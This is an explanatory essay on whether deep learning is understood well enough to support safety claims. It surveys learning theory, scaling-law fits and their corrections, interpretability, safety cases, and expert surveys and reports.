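# Is deep learning understood well enough to predict its safety? What experts dispute and what the evidence shows

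## What would it mean to understand a deep learning system?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds software out of neural networks with many layers. Image recognition, machine translation, and the large language models behind chatbots and software agents all depend on it. Programmers write the code that trains a network, but the rules the network uses to tell a cow from a camel, if "rules" is the right word, come from the training. A part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's instructions is called a *learned component*.

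Researchers and engineers disagree about whether anyone understands learned components well enough to say in advance that one is safe. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "understand" means. A person who says that nobody understands neural networks may mean that no theory explains why training works so well, that nobody can follow the computation inside a given model, or that models keep surprising the people who build them. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the other two.

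### How a network gets its behaviour

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system in terms of its architecture, dataset, task and learning rule.

The architecture is a fixed arrangement of simple operations. In the plainest design, units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its *weights*, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a score for each possible label. A toy network may have about a hundred adjustable weights and constants, while large models have hundreds of billions.

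The dataset supplies examples, such as photographs with their correct labels. The task takes the form of a *loss*, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The learning rule then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

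Take a network with one weight *w*, whose output is *w* times its input. The only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, and the weight starts at 1. The output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update adds 0.8 to the weight, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the squared error to 5.76. After enough repetitions *w* settles at 3, although nobody programmed that value in. Real training repeatedly updates every weight at once in the same way, starting from random values. Wolfram points out in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that a second run with different random numbers produces a different network.

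Anyone who has a network's files can print every weight and record every intermediate value, but they won't find a line of code that defines a cow. The programmers chose the loss function and the data, and the training updates determined the behaviour. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls networks "structurally transparent" because their weights and values can be inspected, but grants that their inner workings elude understanding.

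### Four kinds of understanding

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the common example of a classifier trained on photographs of camels on sand and cows on grass. The classifier does well until it has to classify a cow on sand. There are at least four things to understand about this failure, and a person can understand any one of them without understanding the others.

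One thing to understand is the training process in general. Each update favours using anything in the picture that lowers the loss, whether that is the animal or the grass around it. This suggests a remedy, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tried in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto random backgrounds and trained a classifier on the result. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8% across five test sets that kept the right object but changed the background. On backgrounds with no object, it scored about 15%, little better than the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. Someone who understood the training process could predict most of this without examining the network's internals.

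A different kind of understanding is knowing how one trained model computes its outputs, such as which units respond to grass and how they raise the score for "cow". Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, partly achieved this for one Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines the evidence from them into a single summary. In some of the model's mistakes, many patches contained evidence of the correct object, but that evidence was lost in the summary. By going back to the patches, the researchers recovered up to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on the images they analysed. But most of the loss in accuracy came from images whose patches contained little evidence of the object to begin with, which this explanation does not cover.

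Understanding a system can also mean knowing its behaviour well enough to forecast it. Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them less and less, and tested 35 models on the resulting images. Every model's accuracy fell, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched scenes. When they removed the object altogether, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among a thousand classes. A reader could use these results to make a decent forecast for a thirty-sixth model without knowing how it works inside.

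Even perfect predictions of a network's outputs would not reveal how it computes them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probability distribution at the time of measurement. No number of such measurements can tell them apart. The same construction gives every network with loops a loop-free counterpart that matches it at any chosen delay.

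The last kind of understanding is knowing why a safety property must hold. For the classifier, this would mean knowing why no background in a stated set can make it label a cow as something else. Neither a smooth curve of average accuracy nor an account of how the classifier learns to rely on grass gives that reason.

Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. The physics is *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of training. The biology is *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained model. The psychology studies what a model can do and how it tends to act. Showing that a harm will not occur is a task for *assurance*, which is not on their list. Assurance is the engineering work of justifying a safety claim with evidence and argument, and it may draw on all three sciences.

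Safety assurance does not require complete understanding of a system, according to the account that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. For Elgin, to understand a subject is to hold a connected body of information, grounded in fact, that supports further inference and perhaps action. It may include simplifications that are strictly false, provided they are true enough for the decision at hand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose to test a decision-maker's understanding by their ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. This standard is demanding, but someone can meet it without knowing what every weight does.

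### The parts of a safety claim

A *safety claim* states that, under stated conditions, a system will not cause a named harm or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. For a driverless tractor that uses an image classifier to spot people, the claim might be that the tractor will strike a person less than once in ten million working hours, in daylight, on the mapped fields of one region. A claim that leaves out the harm, the rate or the conditions, such as "the system is safe", is too vague to check because nobody could say what would violate it.

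How confident we should be in a prediction is separate from what it predicts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecast of sun all day tomorrow. If the record shows that one such forecast in twenty is wrong, the listener should be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, and it is distinct from the forecast even when the forecast itself contains a probability. A developer can therefore make a bold claim with modest confidence, or have more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that a given loss has at most a given chance of happening.

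Confidence in an argument also falls quickly as the argument grows. A *safety case* is a structured document that argues from evidence, through intermediate claims, to a top claim that a system is safe for a given use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components, all necessary and independent, required 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Separate lines of argument for the same claim might lower the confidence each component needs.

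*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "marginal" claims, which avoid absolute rates by stating that a new system is at least as safe as the previous version on specified measures. These claims are easier to support than absolute ones, but they are only as strong as the evidence that the previous version was safe.

### Averages, worst cases and changed conditions

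An *average-case prediction* concerns what a network does typically or in aggregate, such as its mean error over inputs drawn from some source. A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a defined set. The gap between them can be very large. Xiao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the object's own class. They also searched for backgrounds that would make a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of the objects.

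Which of these figures matters depends on who or what picks the background. A safety claim that gives a rate is about an average, the share of occasions on which harm occurs, so average-case knowledge is useful for safety. But the average has to cover the conditions of actual use and be precise enough to capture very rare events, which is difficult to achieve by testing alone. The average provides little assurance if an opponent chooses the inputs.

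*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a network met in training or testing and those it meets in use. The cow on the sand is a small example. Average performance measured on grass does not guarantee the same performance on sand. A worst-case guarantee still holds after a shift if the new inputs stay within the set it covers. Detecting when inputs fall outside that set is a separate problem, and Nguyen notes that no universally robust test exists for whether an input lies outside what the training data covered.

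### "You can only run it"

Some critics think trying to understand a deep learning system is hopeless, because the only way to learn what a network does with an input is to run it on that input. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which promotes networks as models of the brain, says that "to know what the model predicts, one needs to run the model."

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, bases an argument about safety on this. Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and that has passed 120 tests. A pocket calculator that passed the same tests would deserve trust, because engineers have a short theory of how it multiplies and the tests confirm that theory. The table has no theory shorter than itself, so its next answer may be wrong. Worden argues that a trained network is like the table, because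 its only theory is a catalogue of billions of weights, which can only be used to simulate the network. On this view, passing a test is evidence only about that test. Worden concludes that safety must rest on a *guard*, a separate system that can veto the network's output.

Wolfram reaches a related view by experiment. He built grids of cells in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, then made random changes and kept those that did no harm, until a pattern survived for exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded repeatedly. Most of its solutions had no recognisable mechanism, though a person could build a simple one by putting a single cell in the right place. Wolfram suspects that training also finds computations that happen to work. He expects no "general narrative explanation" of them, only limited cases where a shortcut exists.

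The usual reply is that nothing in the system is hidden. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since the equations of training are explicit and every quantity in them can be measured. In a blog essay, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) argues that the phrase "black box" combines two separate complaints, that people cannot look inside and that they have not finished understanding what they see. Henry compares the situation to that of a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

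The reply is correct, but it does not answer Worden's argument, because Worden never says that the weights are hidden. If anything, the worm example supports Worden's argument. The question is whether any calculation from the weights is better than running the network.

One can deduce some general properties of a network without running it. For example, a network whose last step is a ReLU never outputs a negative number, whatever its weights or input. This property is trivial, but it contradicts Worden's claim that nobody can deduce any general property. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a less trivial example, in which networks output zero on nearly every input. Random trials would need exponentially many attempts to find an exception, but a procedure that reads selected weights detects in constant time that exceptions exist.

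*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method describes the spread of values at each layer with a few summary statistics, then uses the weights to calculate how the next layer transforms them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. The main results are for untrained networks with random weights and inputs of pure noise.

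ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why understanding a system would help most with rare events. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure needs about three million trials to estimate the chance of an alarm at 10⁻¹⁸, rather than the roughly 10¹⁸ trials needed without that knowledge. ARC does not expect people to be able to read the structure of a real network. It hopes instead for an explanation that an algorithm could use, even if the explanation is as long as the network itself. If that hope is sound, Worden cannot conclude that a theory is useless because it is enormous.

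The sceptical thesis is therefore false as a universal statement. It may still be close to the truth for the largest trained models, because these counterexamples involve networks that are random, specially constructed or imaginary. The thesis is also only about single inputs. Running the network may well be the best way to find its output on one photograph, but a safety claim covers all the photographs it will be given.

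### Four questions to ask of any evidence

Theorems, measurements of a model's internals and test scores are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask what each one predicts, how accurately, under what conditions, and which safety claim follows from it.

The work of Bersch and colleagues can serve as a test case. They predict that average accuracy falls as the background suits the object less. It fell in all 35 models, though the size of the drop varied by a factor of about two. This result is for objects pasted into scenes, with mismatch measured by how image classifiers group the classes. Measuring mismatch with WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, gave a curve with a different shape. On a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with mismatch. These findings are a good reason to expect the tractor to miss more people on unfamiliar ground and to test it there before selling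 it, but they don't provide an estimate of how many people it would strike per million hours.

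## How much do experts say is understood?

Two large surveys of AI researchers asked related questions, but neither asked directly how well anyone understands a trained network. Official assessments and press statements have been blunter. Most of what experts say is pessimistic, but they don't all mean the same kind of understanding.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in major AI conferences and journals (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). The researchers asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to find out "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". They explained that an AI gives its true reasons when it correctly describes its internal decision process in terms people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

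Of those who answered, 26% thought this very unlikely (a chance below 10%) and 35% thought it unlikely (10–40%). Another 20% gave it even odds, 15% called it likely and 5% very likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the same survey, reports 912 answers to this question and a 15% response rate for the whole survey.

This forecast also partly reflects how respondents saw the present. Someone who believed in 2023 that users could already learn a system's true reasons would hardly have called it unlikely for 2028. But the question covers only explanations that the AI gives to users. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still think that specialists will be able to trace the decision, or that a good theory of training is close.

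Around 650 participants also answered questions about AI systems in 2043, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems would "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans". The median respondent gave an even chance that people could trust some of these systems to explain their own actions accurately. The answers about 2028 look less hopeful, but that question was about typical systems, whereas a single trustworthy system would satisfy the 2043 question.

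Wording strongly affects the answers in surveys like this, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their median respondent expected something like general human-level performance by 2047 but full automation of labour not until 2116, although the two milestones are closely related. The exact percentages for 2028 warrant the same caution.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, with a response rate of 7.6%. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common category of answer, at 10.6%. Another 3.8% of answers fell into the category "black box", meaning a lack of transparency or explainability. One respondent in this category wrote, "We still lack a strong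 theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." Doubt about whether experts truly understand AI systems was a separate category, with 1.6% of answers.

The question behind the 3.8% figure measured priorities, so it doesn't show how many researchers find networks opaque. A researcher may take opacity for granted and worry more about fraud. The team also asked respondents which of four statements about explaining AI decisions best matched their opinion. On average, researchers were less concerned about explanation than members of the British public. They might understand the systems better or have grown used to working without explanations, but the survey can't show which.

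O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They object mainly to its question about human extinction, but the criticism could also apply to the 2028 question, which is a forecast too. Both surveys are also getting old, and more recent polling, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has covered other subjects, such as AI's impact on society over the next 20 years.

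### Official assessments

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official consensus. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to its executive summary, "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood", new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

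According to the main text, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads information across many neurons. Techniques for looking inside a model need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Researchers also cannot reliably train a model to behave as they intend, partly because the training objective captures only some of what developers want. For example, a developer may want accurate and helpful answers, but the training rewards correct guesses of the next word.

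The most important passage for safety claims compares AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A developer can claim a specific rate of harmful behaviour, but nobody can yet justify that rate to the standard an aircraft regulator would expect.

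Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so their conclusion may not apply to a narrow image classifier on a tractor. They drew on evidence published before December 2025. They note that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so the report is weaker evidence of agreement than a vote would be.

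*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published slightly later, in August, reports that some developers use mechanistic interpretability to supplement their evaluations of models and to monitor models in operation. But it says it is unclear how broadly useful the new techniques are, or whether they can compete with simple baselines, including methods that don't look inside the model. It is similarly cautious about research on model behaviour, which can provide evidence that a system will stay safe in new situations but may not mature enough to verify safety.

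### Laboratories and academics

Press coverage tends to reduce all of this to one admission by AI developers. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that the companies that build large language models "don't know exactly why or how they work" and that none of them disputes this. Fifteen months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in the same column that AI's creators admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it".

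The people they quote make narrower points. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. His statement is about AI's effects on the world after release, and it would be true even if engineers could explain every weight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, said that developers are less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software and are instead "sort of growing" the model. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that auditing models is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Hubinger is concerned with whether an auditor can discover a model's *dispositions*, its tendencies to act in certain ways across situations.

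The same day, Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring the thoughts of AI models to keep getting harder. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, which people or other programs can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, which the company said was unintentional. If models write down less of their reasoning, observers lose a source of evidence, even if interpretability research has not regressed.

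All these speakers work in or around the industry. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. It is hard to say which way such a stake would bias these speakers, because a company might play down its ignorance to reassure customers or exaggerate it because a mysterious product sounds powerful.

The research literature is at least as blunt as the press statements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Fazl Barez of Oxford and colleagues, concludes about AI systems that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do". According to the University of Oxford's *Survey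 explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026), Barez and his colleagues do not consider understanding a solution to AI safety on its own. In September, in an *Expert Comment* piece headlined "Flying blind into the AI age", Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Experts' lack of understanding is partly due to limited access. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the claim that nobody fully understands the internal mechanisms of AI systems as a "common refrain among experts". It adds that outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the latest models, and that findings about last year's open models may not apply to this year's. So when an academic says "we" don't understand these systems, "we" may mean only outside researchers.

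### Who holds what

These statements come from several schools of thought. Simon and colleagues speak for theorists who want a physics-like account of training. Andrew Gordon Wilson gave a statistical view in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Leo Gao and Neel Nanda are interpretability researchers who published essays in 2025, Gao in favour of an "ambitious" version of their field and Nanda in favour of a "pragmatic" one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby work on the assurance of critical computer systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

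| Holder | Position | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | A scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. | The training process |
| Wilson | Established statistical ideas already explain why large networks generalise. | Success on new data |
| Gao | Researchers should still aim for a full account of how networks work. | The computation inside a model |
| Nanda | Interpretability should solve concrete safety problems, even with partial understanding. | Whatever the problem requires |
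| Bloomfield and Rushby | Engineers should not trust learned components and should put guards around them. | Why a safety property holds |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Building superintelligent AI with so little understanding would be catastrophic. | What a far more capable model would do |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Safety depends more on use and institutions than on the model. | The system in its setting |

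### Which disagreements are real

Wilson's and Barez's claims are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Wilson explains why a network with enough capacity to memorise its training data can still do well on new data. Barez and colleagues want to know what the finished network computes. A person could accept Wilson's whole argument and still be unable to say why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

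Nguyen holds several of these views together. Nguyen calls networks structurally transparent and points out that researchers can predict the final loss of an expensive training run before they pay for it. But Nguyen also says that existing theory often cannot specify in advance when a network will generalise or remain reliable, and that most successes in AI come from experiments that no theory predicted. A reader could quote Nguyen selectively to argue either that experts understand deep learning or that they don't.

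Theorists and safety engineers can also both be right, because a theory of training might predict average outcomes very well without convincing Bloomfield and Rushby to trust a particular component with someone's life.

Even the pessimists make distinctions of this kind. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes efforts to understand AI internals as "still in their infancy". It notes that researchers usually study a model's activations, the values it computes while running, which bear on what the AI is thinking. It is harder to explain why the AI thinks that. A laboratory can therefore report progress on the easier question without refuting the pessimists.

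Other disagreements remain even when everyone defines their terms. Wilson and Nguyen probably still differ over how much existing theory explains, because Nguyen wants predictions made in advance, and a theory can explain generalisation without supplying them. Gao and Nanda have the same networks and the same kind of understanding in mind, but they disagree about whether a full account is a sensible research goal. The doubts in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* apply whichever of them is right, because an explanation, full or partial, is not much use if a simple baseline works just as well.

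Experts also dispute whether evidence about a learned component can ever justify trusting it. Hubinger hopes that better techniques will let auditors keep up with the models. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead trust simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means.

Experts disagree most about what follows from our ignorance of models' inner workings. Kapoor belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Both can accept this ignorance and still reject Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion by arguing that safety depends mostly on what people let the models do.

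## What can the mathematical theory of deep learning predict?

Most successful predictions in deep learning theory are about training. Theorists can calculate how fast a simplified network learns each part of its task, when gradient descent becomes unstable, and how to change the learning rate when making a network wider. They are much less able to calculate what a trained network will do.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues grouped this work under the name "learning mechanics". They see five signs that a theory is emerging: simplified networks with exact solutions, limits in which huge networks become easier to describe, empirical laws about aggregate quantities, a partial theory of training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share. But they think the theory is far from complete. In their introduction, they call current understanding "primitive" and concede that most training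 methods came from trial and error.

### Solving a simple network exactly

A *deep linear network* is an ordinary network with no ReLU or similar function between its layers. Extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one. But they change how the network learns, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. In 2014 Saxe and two co-authors found conditions under which the training of these networks can be described by separate equations, one for each component of the task.

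Suppose a two-layer network has to learn a component of strength *s*, and represents it by the product *u* of one weight in each layer. If the loss is ½(*s* − *u*)², the two weights start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, gradient descent follows the equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Growth is slow while *u* is small, speeds up, then levels off as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at 0.01, a component of strength 4 is half learned at time 0.75, and a component of strength 1 at time 2.3. The network learns the strong components first, in separate bursts. This ordering comes from depth, because with a single layer the equation would be du/dt = *s* − *u*, and starting from zero every component would be half learned at the same time.

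Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The equations for linear networks suggest an explanation, but they do not prove that it holds for networks with ReLUs. Theorists have solved some special cases that are nonlinear in both the weights and the data, but they have no general method.

### Very wide networks

Physicists can describe the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and theorists hope to treat the units of a very wide layer the same way. Their results depend on how much they scale down the network's output as the width grows.

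If theorists divide a network's output by the square root of its width, each weight barely moves during training, but the many small movements add up to a large change in the output. In this *lazy* regime, the network keeps its random initial features and learns only how to combine them. Theorists can predict a lazy network's average test error quite accurately, but practical networks do learn new features, and the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples they need. If theorists instead divide the output by the full width, the network enters the *rich* regime, where the weights have to move further to have the same effect and the units come to respond to patterns in the data.

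Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the difference.

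### Forecasting the average error

A *scaling law* is an empirical formula that relates a network's average error to its size, its data and its training compute. A common form for language models is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights and constants), and *D* is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training text. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the other two terms as the added loss from using a model too small to represent everything in the data and the added loss from having too little data to learn from.

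Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published a set of constants in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained. At full precision, the constants are *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7, and the exponents are *a* = 0.3392 for size and *b* = 0.2849 for data.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423, or about 1.921. This means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 15%, taking the geometric mean over the text.

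These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* gives corrected values of 1.8172 for *E*, 482.01 for *A* and 2085.43 for *B*, with exponents of 0.3478 for model size and 0.3658 for data.

The same model now gets a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. That is within 3% of the first answer, but the two formulas imply very different ways of dividing compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For the compute in this example, the original constants give the lowest loss at about 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give it at about 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20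 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

The published error bars were also far too narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the exponent that relates the best model size to the compute budget and found that its confidence interval should have been about 0.045 wide, over forty times the reported width. The central estimate of 0.50 held up, and so did the main finding that model size and data should grow together. A forecast of average loss can evidently be good even when the constants behind it are uncertain.

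### Can theory supply the exponents?

Engineers got every constant in these formulas by fitting a curve to finished training runs. A theory of scaling would let them calculate at least the exponents before training. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the field, explains that this would be a very good test because an exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

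Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest for the case where data is the bottleneck. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. If the correlation between tokens *n* places apart shrinks like *n* to the power −β, and the random noise in a sample of *P* tokens shrinks like one over the square root of *P*, then a model can detect correlations only up to a distance that grows like *P* to the power 1/(2β). More data therefore lets the model use more context. The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls with the length of the context, like *n* to the power −γ. Combining the two gives

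$$L(P) - L_{\infty} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited data and context.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For the Wikipedia articles in WikiText, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The losses fell at rates compatible with the predictions, although the uncertainty on the WikiText figure was fairly large, at ±0.025.

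This result is impressive, but the prediction relies partly on trained networks. Counting word sequences directly is infeasible for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the networks' losses. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context its data makes detectable, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their tests covered useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

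Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose an incompatible explanation for large models. They argue that the mathematics of *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, makes the exponent for training time one third for any text. In their account, the exponent for data is also one third when each training step uses new text, and the text and the architecture change only the coefficients. When they let the exponent vary for four models from the public Pythia family, the best fits were between 0.31 and 0.37.

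The choice of exponent has large practical consequences:

| Exponent for data | Origin | Data needed to halve the data-limited part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 136 times as much |
| 0.185 | Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 42 times as much |
| 0.285 | Original Chinchilla fit | 11 times as much |
| 0.333 | Liu and Gore | 8 times as much |
| 0.366 | Epoch AI's refit | 7 times as much |

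Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different times, with the text setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later. If so, a complete theory would also have to predict when that change happens. They present their own view as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

Rigorous proofs lag further behind. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that they have moved beyond linear regression to shallow networks that learn features, but do not cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived exact laws for a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one, and their curves closely matched experiments on two text collections. They write that explanations from first principles "remain limited" even in simple settings like this. Simon and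 colleagues credit Cagnetta's team with progress but say that no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly across realistic settings.

### The edge of stability

A short calculation gives, without any fitting, the maximum sharpness at which gradient descent remains stable. The *sharpness* of a network is the curvature of its loss in the most steeply curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives).

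Take a loss with a single weight *w*, a minimum at *w*\* and constant curvature *h*:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(w-w^{*})^2$$

Its gradient is *h*(*w* − *w*\*), so a step with learning rate η gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^{*} = (1-\eta h)(w_t - w^{*})$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive *h* means *h* must be less than 2/η. If *h* is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

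The network from the first section, with one weight, input 2 and correct answer 6, has a loss of (2*w* − 6)² and a curvature of 8, so its learning rate must stay below 0.25 for training to converge. At the earlier rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by 0.6. At 0.3 the factor is −1.4, so the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and keeps moving farther from the solution.

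In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Simon and colleagues describe 2021 experiments in which Cohen and co-workers trained three architectures on small photographs, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. Halving the learning rate η doubled the plateau. According to the simple calculation, training at this level should be on the verge of diverging, but the loss kept falling.

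The explanation is that the curvature changes during training. Consider a loss of ½*yx*², whose curvature in the *x* direction is *y*. If *y* is too large, *x* oscillates with growing swings. But the gradient in the *y* direction is ½*x*², so larger swings make gradient descent reduce *y* faster, until the oscillation dies away. In 2022 Damian and co-workers generalized this self-correction. Cohen and others later showed that a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training for several learning rules.

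It is still unclear why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The explanation is most complete for training on the full dataset at every step, but engineers normally use a small random batch. Nobody has established how sharpness affects what the network learns, which is what would matter for safety.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that engineers choose before training. The best value usually changes with the size of the network, and trying many values on a very large model would be too expensive. The *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP, lets engineers find a good value on a small model and use it on a large one.

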